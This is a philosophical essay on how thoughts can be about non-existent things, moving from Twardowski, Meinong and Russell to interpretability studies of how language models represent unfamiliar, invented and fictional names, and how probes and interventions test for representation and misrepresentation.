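Adverbial theories try to explain how someone can think about something that does not exist. To dance a waltz is to dance in a certain way, not to stand in a relation to a waltz that was already there. Similarly, to think of a unicorn is to think in a certain way, which we could call "unicornly". In the 1970s Frank Jackson raised what became the standard objection. Someone who imagines a red square and a green circle imagines redly, squarely, greenly and circularly, but so does someone who imagines a green square and a red circle. To distinguish the two, we could use a single adverb, "red-squarely", for imagining a red square. But then we'd have to explain why everyone who imagines red-squarely also imagines something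 red.

*A Neo-Searlean Theory of Intentionality* (Georgalis, 2022) defends an answer from John Searle that relies on content. Every intentional state has a content, which sets the conditions a thing must satisfy to be the state's object. The object of Ponce de León's wish would have to be a spring whose water makes people young. No such spring exists, so his wish has no object, but the conditions still specify what he was looking for. Thoughts of Zeus and Pegasus differ because their contents set different conditions.

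The difficulty is that the wrong thing might satisfy the conditions. Saul Kripke argued that a Victorian detective who happened to do everything Sherlock Holmes does in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories still wouldn't be Holmes, because Conan Doyle wasn't writing about him. A follower of Searle could add the condition that the man must be the source of the stories. This excludes the detective, but many readers who think of Holmes have never considered such a condition.

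### Allowing relations to things that do not exist

Twardowski separated content from object in *On the Content and Object of Presentations* (1894). Three of his arguments were:

- If I truly deny that there is a golden mountain, the mountain doesn't exist. But the content of my thought does exist, because I am thinking it.
- The mountain I think of is golden, but the content of my thought isn't made of gold.
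- "The birthplace of Mozart" and "the city on the site of the Roman town of Juvavum" have different contents but the same object, Salzburg.

The argument about Salzburg is the safest because it involves only a real city. The argument about gold assumes that a mountain can be golden without existing, which many philosophers deny.

Twardowski still held that every thought has an object, even if that object doesn't exist. If I talk about the golden mountain, I mean a mountain and not something in my head. He therefore had to deny that relations hold only between things that exist. But if the contents of thoughts already distinguish a thought of Zeus from a thought of Pegasus, it isn't clear what the non-existent objects add.

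Alexius Meinong, another student of Brentano's, published a general theory of nonexistent objects in 1904. On his view, an object can have properties whether or not it exists, so the golden mountain is golden and the round square is both round and square. This makes it easy to say that Ponce de León was looking for something. Bertrand Russell objected that, by the same reasoning, "the existing golden mountain" would exist. Later defenders such as Terence Parsons replied that describing a thing as golden can make it golden, but describing it as existing can't make it exist. They then need a principled way to separate properties like being golden from properties like existing, and they still have to accept that there are things that do not exist.

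Crane also says that every thought has an object, but he doesn't think "intentional objects" are a special kind of thing. He uses "object" as in "object of attention". A noise, a face and a sum can all be objects of attention, and they have nothing in common except that someone attends to them. Some of the things people think about exist and others don't.

This avoids a theory of what non-existent objects are like, but Crane still has to explain how "Some of the things we think about do not exist" can be true if there are no such things. He tries to explain truths about what doesn't exist through truths about what does. For example, what people did at Olympia may make it true that Zeus was worshipped there. Georgalis finds this explanation plausible but thinks it removes the need for non-existent objects. He also accuses Crane of confusing the *idea* of an intentional object, which any theory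 needs, with the claim that every thought has one. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since both Crane and Searle deny that an intentional object is a peculiar kind of entity.

### Denying that we think of such things

In *On Denoting* (1905) Russell gave an analysis that lets us deny the third claim. "The Fountain of Youth is in Florida" seems to be about a fountain, but Russell would analyse it as a claim that exactly one thing has a certain property and that this thing is in Florida. If F stands for being a fountain of youth and G for being in Florida, the claim is

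∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

Read aloud, this is "there is something that is F, nothing else is F, and it is G". The sentence is false because nothing is F. "The Fountain of Youth does not exist" becomes the true claim that there isn't exactly one F. Neither sentence requires a fountain to be about, so strictly speaking people don't think about the fountain. They think about properties, such as being a fountain and restoring youth, and about whether anything has them.

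The analysis also removes an ambiguity in "Ponce de León wanted to find the Fountain of Youth". The sentence could mean that there is exactly one such fountain and he wanted to find it, which is false. It could also mean that he wanted there to be exactly one such fountain and to find it, which could be true.

Names are harder to analyse. Russell held that most ordinary names are abbreviated descriptions. But a child who knows only that Zeus was a Greek god can wonder about Zeus, even though that description fits Apollo just as well. Some attitudes also don't fit the analysis. A reader who loves Anna Karenina doesn't merely believe that exactly one woman has certain properties, or want this to be true.

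Searle's answer is the most convenient of these for explaining what a state in a brain or a machine represents, because it keeps non-existent objects out of the explanation. But it does not explain what gives a physical state the conditions for being a fountain of youth, if no such fountain has ever affected anyone.

### No unicorn ever caused anything

Theories that explain content through causes have difficulty with thoughts about things that don't exist. Unicorns are never present, so their presence never varies and, as with Warsaw's fixed location, no state can have any mutual information with it. A thought of a unicorn therefore carries no information about unicorns. It also carries none about dragons, so mutual information can't determine which of the two the thought is about. Pictures of unicorns do cause thoughts of unicorns, but if causes determined content, these thoughts would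 be about the pictures.

Theories based on functions at first seem to do no better. On these theories, a beaver's splash can mean that a predator is near even if nineteen splashes in twenty are false alarms, provided that there is a predator the twentieth time. But no thought about unicorns has ever occurred in response to a real unicorn.

Baker and colleagues allow that a state can represent something that doesn't exist, such as an imagined unicorn. They find that the loosest usage of "representation", which requires only that a state carry information, is hard to apply to imagination and hallucination, because it is unclear what such states would be a function of.

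One account of how a thought can be about a unicorn is that the thought has parts. Horses and horns exist and have caused many states. If those states have contents, the thought of a horse with a horn can get its content from theirs. The same account also explains how anyone can think of a round square.

However, the parts have to be combined in the right way. If a network simply added a vector for horses to a vector for horns, the sum would be the same for a horned horse and for a horse standing beside a horn. Jackson raised this problem for adverbial theories. Names are again a problem, since the child's "Greek" and "god" are not enough to single out Zeus.

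Another reply appeals to Fodor's asymmetric dependence, which requires laws that connect things with states. A law can hold without any instances, so it might be a law that unicorns would cause thoughts of unicorns if there were any. But a horse with a horn glued to its head would also cause those thoughts. With dogs and foxes, Fodor could ask which of two actual connections depended on the other. Here one of the connections is to animals that have never lived, and unless we already know what "unicorn" means, it is hard to say what would happen if that connection were broken. Zeus is a harder case, because in the myths he often visits people disguised as something else, such as a swan, and they don't think of Zeus. There are also no laws about what a round square would cause.

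The third reply looks at how a system uses the state. Suppose someone mistypes an order and sends the warehouse robot to fetch crate 99, which has never existed. The robot drives along the shelves, scans every barcode and reports failure. We can explain its route by saying that one of its internal states represents its target, a crate numbered 99. An engineer could test this by sticking a "99" label on a crate to see whether the robot stops there. The explanation doesn't require a crate 99 to have caused or rewarded anything, because the search mechanism got its function from successful searches for other crates. Similarly, a builder's plan for a shed guides her work before the shed exists.

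This reply works well, but the robot would accept any crate with the right label, just as Diogenes would have accepted any honest man. Its state is therefore about *a* crate numbered 99, not about one particular crate that doesn't exist. The reply also doesn't cover a daydream about Zeus, which isn't a search or a plan, so nothing would count as its success. Composition and use together can probably explain thoughts about non-existent *kinds* of thing, such as unicorns, but thoughts about non-existent individuals are harder to explain.

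### Whether a state needs this mark

Some thoughts may require their object to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view of *singular* thoughts, which are about one particular thing. On this view, nobody could have believed that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist if Jospin had never existed. That belief is plainly about something, so if the view is right, a state can be intentional without being capable of being about something that doesn't exist.

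In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers found Neptune close to that position. In 1859 he explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by another unknown planet, later called Vulcan, which does not exist. If singular thoughts require their objects, Le Verrier may have had a singular thought about Neptune but could not have had one about Vulcan, even though he reasoned in the same way and prompted searches both times. One could reply that in both cases he was thinking only of *whatever* was disturbing the orbit, not of a particular planet. This seems plausible for Le Verrier when he made the calculations, but less so for astronomers who spent years looking for Vulcan and thought they had seen it.

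Simple detectors give a better reason not to require this mark. A smoke alarm can be wrong, and so can a frog that snaps at a pellet, but neither has a state about a non-existent individual. We could weaken the mark to require only that a state can have its content even when things are not as it represents them. The alarm would then pass, but only because it can be wrong, which the mark of misrepresentation already covers. It seems better to keep the stronger version and treat it as a sign of a richer capacity that only some representing systems have.

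### How language models respond to unfamiliar names

Language models write fluently about Sherlock Holmes and about people nobody has heard of. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when a prompt contains an unfamiliar name. They trained a replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million units that are each active on only a few kinds of text. They used the connections between these units to form hypotheses, then tested the hypotheses by changing activations in the original model.

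When Lindsey and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the sport that "Michael Batkin" plays, it guessed pickleball. When they put the question to it as a chatbot, it apologised and said that it had no record of him. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" units, which are active by default when a user asks something. A second group, for unfamiliar names, makes these units more active. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, units for familiar people and topics suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

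The results of the interventions mostly fit this account. Activating the familiarity units during the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them during the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name units wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the original activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

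Another example from the study counts against the view that the unfamiliar-name units represent a person as non-existent. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, the model said that it couldn't do so with confidence. Units for unknown names were active here too, although Batson exists and co-wrote the study.

The model can also make the opposite mistake. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the familiarity units were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model seems to have recognised the name without having learned the answer. So these units respond to how familiar a name is, which depends on the model's training, and a real person's name can easily be unfamiliar.

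Earlier work had the same limitation. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) selected players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and labelled one "unknown" if Google's Gemma 2 models got all its tested attributes wrong. They found a direction in the models' activations for unknown things, and pushing the activations along it made the smaller model refuse nearly all of 100 questions. But the direction also tended to be active for real songs released after the models' training data ended.

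### Obscure and invented names

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on both real and invented names. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), he used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Before the models produced any answer, he measured how concentrated their activity was in a few units. He scored the results by AUROC, the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen famous name above a randomly chosen name from the comparison group. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

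The measure tracks familiarity, as Brzezinka says, so it is not evidence of a detector of non-existence. It separated famous names from invented ones with scores of 0.95 to 1.00, and famous names from obscure real ones just as well, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00. The difference also had little effect on the models' answers. Of 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, two were refusals and one was a hedge.

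Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small Gemma 2 model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer onwards. Yet the output of one attention head also separated common real things from obscure real ones, with a score of 0.993. The model made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things. One direction that distinguished invented from real things was nearly at right angles (cosine 0.12) to the direction that Galeone and colleagues used to produce refusals. Pushing along the first direction still reduced made-up answers to about 40 per cent. They warn that the angle doesn't predict how well a direction will control behaviour, and the samples were small.

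*Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares a model's activations for real and invented names by finding the words that the difference between them favours. For real names, these words reflected facts, such as radioactivity for Curie, but for the invented "Helena Brandström" they were only pieces of her name, as we would expect if the model had nothing stored about her. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models treat non-existent concepts much as they treat rare real ones, and uses invented concepts to study how models handle rare ones.

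### Familiar things that do not exist

Sherlock Holmes is familiar but doesn't exist, so he can help separate familiarity from existence. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared familiar fiction with invented material in 21 models. One fictional statement was that Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean, and one invented statement was that "Norminsk" is in "Jamoates". They put 100 statements of one kind in a prompt as though they were true, then asked the model about a true statement. They also trained probes that counted one kind or the other as true.

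Dies and colleagues measured how many true statements a model or probe accepted before the change but no longer accepted afterwards. The invented statements generally caused more of these reversals than the fictional ones, and in the experiments with prompts the rate was often above 50 per cent. So models don't respond to everything non-existent in the same way. But the difference is again in familiarity, and it doesn't show that anything in the models marks Bikini Bottom as unreal.

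Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, come closer to the distinction we want, although their main subject is training models to accept false facts. They asked whether a thing was "real or fictional" and compared the probabilities the model gave to those two words. They matched 24 well-known fictional things with 24 real ones of similar types, for example Sherlock Holmes with Arthur Conan Doyle, and did the same for 24 invented names. They then repeated the test on 25 copies of the model, each trained further on documents that assumed one false fact. The table gives the average probability of "real", ignoring all other words:

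| | Well-known fiction | Its real matches | Invented names | Their real matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.008 | 0.946 |
| After training on one false fact | 0.063 | 0.988 | 0.343 | 0.963 |

Familiarity can't explain how the original model distinguishes Holmes from Conan Doyle, since both appear often in its training data. It must have other information that bears on whether they are real. The second row suggests that the model may have two reasons for answering "fictional". Training on a false fact made it much more likely to call invented names real, but hardly changed its answers about well-known fiction. This would make sense if the model has learned that Holmes is a character, but calls "orrenite" fictional only because it doesn't recognise the name. Sutradhar and Roger didn't test that explanation, and the figures describe the model's answers, not its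 internal states. The question also forced a choice between "real" and "fictional", with no option for "I don't know".

### Separating "unfamiliar" from "non-existent"

A study of internal states would need all four combinations:

| | Exists | Does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Arthur Conan Doyle | Sherlock Holmes |
| Unfamiliar | An obscure village | Norlandia |

A direction for unfamiliarity should separate the rows, and a direction for non-existence should separate the columns. The prompts in the bottom row need more information, because an unfamiliar name alone doesn't show whether its bearer exists. A researcher could add a sentence saying that the village has a ferry and 300 inhabitants, or that someone invented it for a game, and check whether the activation moves along the proposed non-existence direction. She should also include the planet Vulcan, which astronomers once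 proposed but which doesn't exist, because if all her non-existent examples come from stories, she might find a direction for fiction instead.

She could then push the activation for "Holmes" towards "exists". If she has found the right direction, the model should still answer that he lived in Baker Street, but it might now also answer that a historian could find his birth certificate. If she has instead found a direction for familiarity, pushing the activation the other way should also make the model stop giving Baker Street as his address.

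Even a successful experiment would show only what the model represents Holmes *as*, and a state can be about something non-existent without representing it as non-existent. Le Verrier's thoughts about Vulcan, for example, represented it as a real planet. To find out whether a state is about Holmes at all, we have to look at where it came from. The American philosopher Keith Donnellan proposed in 1974 that we can trace the use of a name back through the people who passed it on. The chain for "Warsaw" leads back to a city, while the chain for "Holmes" ends with Conan Doyle making up a character.

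A language model's states can inherit a name from a chain of use that began with a real person or from one that began with fiction. If Conan Doyle had secretly been writing the biography of a real detective, the same text would have produced the same network, but its state for "Holmes" would be about a real man.

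## Testing a state in a neural network for information, use and misrepresentation

No study of a network's weights could reveal whether Conan Doyle made Holmes up. But a claim about what a state represents also has consequences inside the network, and a researcher can test those. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three widely held philosophical criteria into experiments on language models. On her proposal, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets these criteria:

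- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition, and expects states to meet them to varying degrees.

One of her examples concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose someone trains it further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. To show that this is more than a figurative description of a wrong answer, the researcher has to find activations that represent parts of speech and show that they represent "waltzes" as a verb.

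### Finding the information

She first trains a probe to predict each word's part of speech from the activations, then tests it on new sentences. The probe's *loss* is the average surprisal of the correct label, meaning −log₂ of the probability the probe gave it. The label's entropy minus this loss is a lower limit on the mutual information between the activations and the label. If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, the entropy is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.3 bits means the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the label.

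However, a probe can succeed because of its own abilities. Activations preserve so much of the input that a powerful probe could recognise each word and learn its part of speech from the labels, even if BERT never sorts words this way. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang give the words random labels and train the same kind of probe on those, a method Harding discusses. If the probe learns the random labels, it can memorise, so its success with the real labels is weak evidence about BERT.

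Simple probes avoid this problem but can miss information. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but if the child gets stuck, the adult may still find the way. So a simple probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

A successful probe may also find information that the network ignores, such as whether a sentence came from a novel or a newspaper.

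### Removing one property and nothing else

To test for use, Harding proposes an intervention that makes probes less certain about the property. A probe that gives "verb" a probability of 95 per cent has an uncertainty of 0.29 bits, and lowering that probability to 60 per cent raises the uncertainty to 0.97 bits. If BERT's judgements then get worse, it was using the information. The intervention has to work on every plausible probe, because nobody knows exactly how the rest of BERT reads the activations. It also has to leave the outputs of probes for other properties almost unchanged.

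The requirement that an intervention leave other properties unchanged is the hardest to meet. Suppose BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" when filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and the preference disappears when we erase the information about which nouns are singular. BERT may have been using that information, but the erasure may also have disrupted its analysis of which noun goes with the verb, which could remove the preference too.

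A toy example with two units shows how this can happen. Let the score for number (singular or plural) lie along (1, 0), the score for sentence structure along (0.6, 0.8), and the activation be (1, 0.5). The score for number is 1, and the score for structure is

0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1

Setting the first unit to zero reduces the score for number to zero, but it also cuts the score for structure to 0.4. If we move the activation to (0, 1.25) instead, the score for number is zero and the score for structure stays at 1.

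We can only protect properties we have thought of, though. Harding recommends checking many of them, since extra probes are easy to add, and making small changes rather than large ones. She also suggests comparing the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

One popular method, iterative null space projection, trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it relies on, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that this can also delete information about other properties, while a non-linear probe may still recover the property the researcher wanted to remove. Another popular method replaces an activation with the one from a sentence that differs in a single respect. This assumes that the model represented the other sentence correctly, which is risky when the aim is to find the model's mistakes.

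An intervention can also have no effect even though the state matters. Yetman gives the example of lightning striking a house during a kitchen fire. Either would have burned the house down, so preventing only one would not have saved it. Networks often have similar backup routes. A researcher can test for them by rerunning the network on the same input with each route switched off separately, and then with both off.

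### Correcting the state

In Harding's test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activation for "waltzes" until the probes correctly classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability, Harding concludes that the original activation misrepresented the word.

One better judgement is weak evidence, because an intervention that made BERT accept every sentence would also produce it. A useful check is to make the same change while BERT processes "John waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" is a verb. If the activation now represents "waltzes" as a noun, BERT should reject the sentence for lacking a verb. It would be hard to explain why the same change makes BERT accept the first sentence and reject the second unless it affects how BERT represents the word's part of speech.

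### A network small enough to check by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that we can test completely. Its task comes from research on animals and children. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether both pairs show the same relation. They do if the objects match within both pairs or differ within both pairs. Chimpanzees can learn the task, but researchers have not found that pigeons can.

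The network receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. The first two stand for one pair and the last two for the other. Four hidden units then compare the members of each pair:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If a pair matches, both of its units are 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. Let d₁ be h₁ + h₂ and d₂ be h₃ + h₄. The remaining layers compute

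y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99 × (d₁ + d₂))

and the answer is "same" when y is 0. The minus sign before 0.99 is essential. With a plus sign, two pairs that both differ would give 1.98 instead of 0, and the network would get them wrong.

Geiger and colleagues compare the network with a simpler circuit that has three steps. It checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether those two results agree. The circuit is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing the network has the same effects, once translated, as making the corresponding change to the circuit. In symbols,

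τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the circuit, i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the circuit, and τ translates the network's values into the circuit's. Here the translation is simple: if the two units for a pair are equal, the pair matches, and if they are unequal, it doesn't.

Now give the network the inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) and interfere with its hidden units:

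| Change | Units for first pair | Units for second pair | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | Same |
| Set the second pair's units to "different" | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.01 | Not the same |
| Set both pairs' units to "different" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | Same |

In the second row, the inputs in the second pair match, but the units for that pair have the value they normally take when the inputs differ. The output is wrong in the way we would expect if those units represent the inputs as different.

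The last row is a problem for Harding's test. Both states are false, but the errors cancel and the answer is right. If we correct only one of the states, y rises to 0.01 and the answer becomes wrong, so by this test neither state misrepresented its pair. To avoid this result, we have to assume that the rest of the system is working properly, as Geiger and colleagues do when they change the state for one pair.

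An answer can also be wrong when both states are right. The match between circuit and network covers only the values the units take when the inputs are 0 or 1. Suppose we feed in (200, 0, 1, 0). Both pairs differ, so the right answer is "same". The hidden units take the values (200, 0) and (1, 0), both of which correctly translate as "different". But y is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, and the network answers "not the same", so the mistake happens after the network has compared each pair.

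### When the translation does the work

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and others trained a network on the same kind of task and found that no set of its units corresponded to a step of the circuit until they rotated the activations. If we accept a simple rotation, we need to ask which other transformations we should accept.

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that allowing any translation makes the result trivial, because every algorithm that solves the same task as the network is an abstraction of it under some translation. According to Geiger and colleagues, the proof covers any network that solves the task, is large enough and has layers that lose almost no information.

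A translation can find a step that isn't there. Suppose a circuit works out the final answer directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output, while a separate part checks whether the first pair matches but has no effect on the answer. Nothing in this circuit examines the second pair alone, but we can work out whether it matches from the answer and the result for the first pair. A translation can therefore combine these two values and call the result "second pair matches". To change that supposed step without changing the others, we would have to replace the rule that one part of the circuit follows, whereas in the small network we only had to set two units to new values.

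Geiger and colleagues still accept that the odd circuit implements the three-step one in a minimal sense, because the translation would allow someone to control it, but they deny that this has to explain much. A better test is whether the translation works on new inputs. A child who compares faces and shapes by following the three steps should also succeed with arrows, if she can tell "up" from "down". Likewise, a translation fitted on faces should still predict the effects of interventions when the network compares arrows.

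### Errors that nobody planted

When we changed the units ourselves, we knew they were wrong. A false state is harder to identify when the network makes a mistake unaided. Suppose a network compares pairs drawn from 100 shapes and wrongly answers that a hexagon and an octagon match. Its internal state is the one it usually has for matching pairs. We would naturally say that this state misrepresents the two shapes as the same.

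But then the three-step circuit doesn't describe this network exactly. It would if its middle step checked for "the same shape, or a hexagon with an octagon" instead. Under that description, the internal state was correct even though the final answer was wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, with shapes in place of dogs and foxes. To say that the state was wrong, we have to prefer a description that fits the network less well.

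Geiger and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons for doing so. One is that the larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would make the three-step circuit an ideal towards which the network moves. This is a good reason where it applies, because the standard doesn't come from the researcher. But many networks stop learning before people use them, so we would have to look for the correction in their training.

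Their other reason is that simpler descriptions are likely to make better predictions. Whether this holds for the hexagon and octagon depends on how the network responds when we redraw them at other sizes. If it tells them apart, the earlier confusion was an accident rather than a rule, and the simple description predicts better. If it confuses them at every size, the exact description predicts better, because it agrees with the simple one about every other pair and is also right about this one. Brevity is then the simple description's only advantage.

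The advantage in brevity may be small. With 100 shapes there are 10,000 ordered pairs, so naming one exception takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits. If there are 300 exceptions, all pairs with nearly identical outlines, listing them takes about 4,000 bits. It would be much shorter to say that the network checks whether outlines nearly coincide, and this would also let us predict how it treats new shapes. But under that description the network is correct about the hexagon and octagon, because their outlines nearly coincide, so choosing the simpler description removes the error we hoped to explain.

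Simplicity and prediction are therefore reasonable grounds for choosing a description, but a description chosen on those grounds may not count a particular state as mistaken. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that a good explanation depends partly on the interests of the people who want it. If they are right, someone who wants to predict the network's every answer and someone who wants to teach it about shapes could reasonably disagree about whether its state was wrong.

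### From Othello to a large language model

The best-known early attempt to run all three tests on a trained network used the model that learned Othello from lists of moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues built it in 2023 without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Yetman reports that up to 99.99 per cent of the moves it suggested were legal. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li's team retrained it with a quarter of the tree of possible games left out. On games from the whole tree, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal.

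To test whether the model used the information that probes had found about the board, Neel Nanda and colleagues added a vector to its activations at each layer to change a disc from "yours" to "mine". In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. Suppose a row contains one of my discs, then one of yours, then an empty square. I can move to the empty square and trap your disc. If the middle disc is mine instead, that move is illegal unless it traps a disc in another direction. Changing one disc can therefore change which moves are legal in predictable ways.

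The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The actual game had not changed, so the internal state was now false, and the model made the kind of mistake that would be expected from a state with that content.

Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game the model often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board, probably because nearly every empty square is a legal move by then. The same intervention might therefore have little effect then. The model could still have a state that matches the board without needing that state to compute its next move.

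Lee and colleagues argue that a claim to have found a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the property and the test data. Othello is a convenient case because its rules determine the right answer for every square, whereas rules rarely determine the right answer for the text that large models process.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Units for Texas became active between the question and the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the activity of these units with that of units for California, leaving the question unchanged, the model answered "Sacramento", which would have been right if Dallas were in California.

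The altered units may represent only California, and "California" by itself is neither true nor false, so changing them may not have made the model falsely represent Dallas as being in California. In the Othello model, the state for a square represents whose disc is on it, so it can misrepresent the square. To show the same for Dallas, we would have to find what connects "Dallas" with "California" in the model. One test would be to ask about two cities at once, say Dallas and Chicago, and try to change the U.S. state that the model assigns to one without affecting the other. Williams and colleagues consider it an open question how models combine representations of things and properties into representations of whole facts.

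Geiger and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Jing Huang and colleagues, that used interventions to predict when language models would succeed. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant gave the price in an unfamiliar currency such as Turkish lira. Roughly, a model gets a variant right if it matches the new input to the procedure it already uses. Finding the variables in that procedure therefore helped to predict the model's answers. An overly flexible translation would probably fail this kind of test on new cases.

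### Does a state have to be capable of error?

Harding includes misrepresentation among her criteria because we want to explain failures as well as successes. If BERT judges most sentences correctly because it uses information about parts of speech, misrepresenting a word's part of speech can explain why it misjudged the sentence about waltzes.

Yetman does not include the capacity to misrepresent among his conditions, which concern only information and its role in robust behaviour. He argues that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing, since its effects depend on how the system uses the state. A map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly is as good as a perfect map for a driver who stays on the highways. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation, yet nobody can know something false.

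The map of Toronto and the two errors that cancelled in the small network show that a false representation need not cause a failure. But Harding requires only that the state *could* be wrong, and Yetman grants this by calling parts of the map incorrect. Knowledge doesn't seem to be a counterexample either. If you know that a shop is shut, your belief is true, but you could have had the same belief on a day when it was open.

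Without a requirement about error, Yetman's conditions also seem to allow too many contents. The animal's brain state that responds to dogs and to foxes at dusk carries information about "dog or fox at dusk" and can play a causal role in reliably avoiding both. It therefore meets his conditions for the content "dog or fox at dusk", on which it is never wrong, as well as for the content "dog".

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask a narrower question: what would make a state in a language model count as a belief? They look for a state that marks sentences as true or false, and propose four standards for it:

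- *Accuracy*: the marks are mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- *Coherence*: they fit together logically and don't change when someone rewords a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: we can read them in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on them in producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein think a separate criterion for misrepresentation is redundant. A state that marks sentences as true can mark a false sentence as true, and their test for use already includes switching the marks.

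This seems right once we know that the mark means "true". But Herrmann and Levinstein themselves point out that other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", may coincide with truth on every sentence suitable for a test. If the mark means that most Westerners believe the sentence, then marking a popular myth is not a mistake. So we don't need misrepresentation as a fifth standard for belief, but we need tests on myths and other cases where what counts as an error depends on what the mark means.

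### False outputs and false states

When a language model states something false or invented as though it were fact, people call it a *hallucination*. The name describes the output and leaves the cause open:

| | Relevant state is true | Relevant state is false | No relevant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | Ordinary correct answer | Errors that cancel | Lucky guess |
| False output | Lie, role play or a later slip | Mistake carried through | Unlucky guess |

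Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it has an internal state with this content, we would expect related mistakes, so it might also answer that the Australian parliament meets in Sydney. Correcting the state should correct both answers. If the model was only guessing, it may answer the question about parliament correctly, or name a different capital when you ask again.

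Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays pickleball, but this gives us no reason to think that it already had a false state about his sport. Its error in crediting a paper to Andrej Karpathy is harder to classify, because strongly suppressing the model's units for familiar names made it decline to answer instead. By Harding's test, this error looks like misrepresentation, since changing the state improved the output.

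However, the name *was* familiar. If the units represent familiarity, they were correct, and the error came from later processing that treats a familiar name as a reason to answer. They misrepresented the situation only if they represent something like "the answer is available". To test this, we could ask the model where Karpathy has worked, which we assume it knows, and what he has written. If the units are equally active for both questions, they more likely represent familiarity. If they are more active for the first question, that supports the other reading.

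A model that has the facts right can also produce a false output. Williams and colleagues note that jokes, fiction and role play produce false statements that are not lies. Philosophers usually define a lie as an assertion that the speaker doesn't believe, so finding lies by looking inside a model requires finding something like its beliefs.

If a user asks a model to play a medieval astronomer, it may say that the Sun goes round the Earth. The model may have one state for how the Sun and Earth actually move and another for what the astronomer thinks. A researcher could test this by changing each state in turn. If the model keeps the two apart, changing the state for the astronomer's opinion should change what he says, but not what the model says about the Sun once the user ends the game. Changing the state for the facts should change what the model says after the game, but not what the astronomer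 says during it. If a probe were trained only on plain statements, where what the text asserts is also true, the researcher couldn't tell which state it was reading.

Work on *truth probes* gives reason for caution. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get every plain sentence right and every negated one wrong, and so score 50 per cent on an equal mixture.

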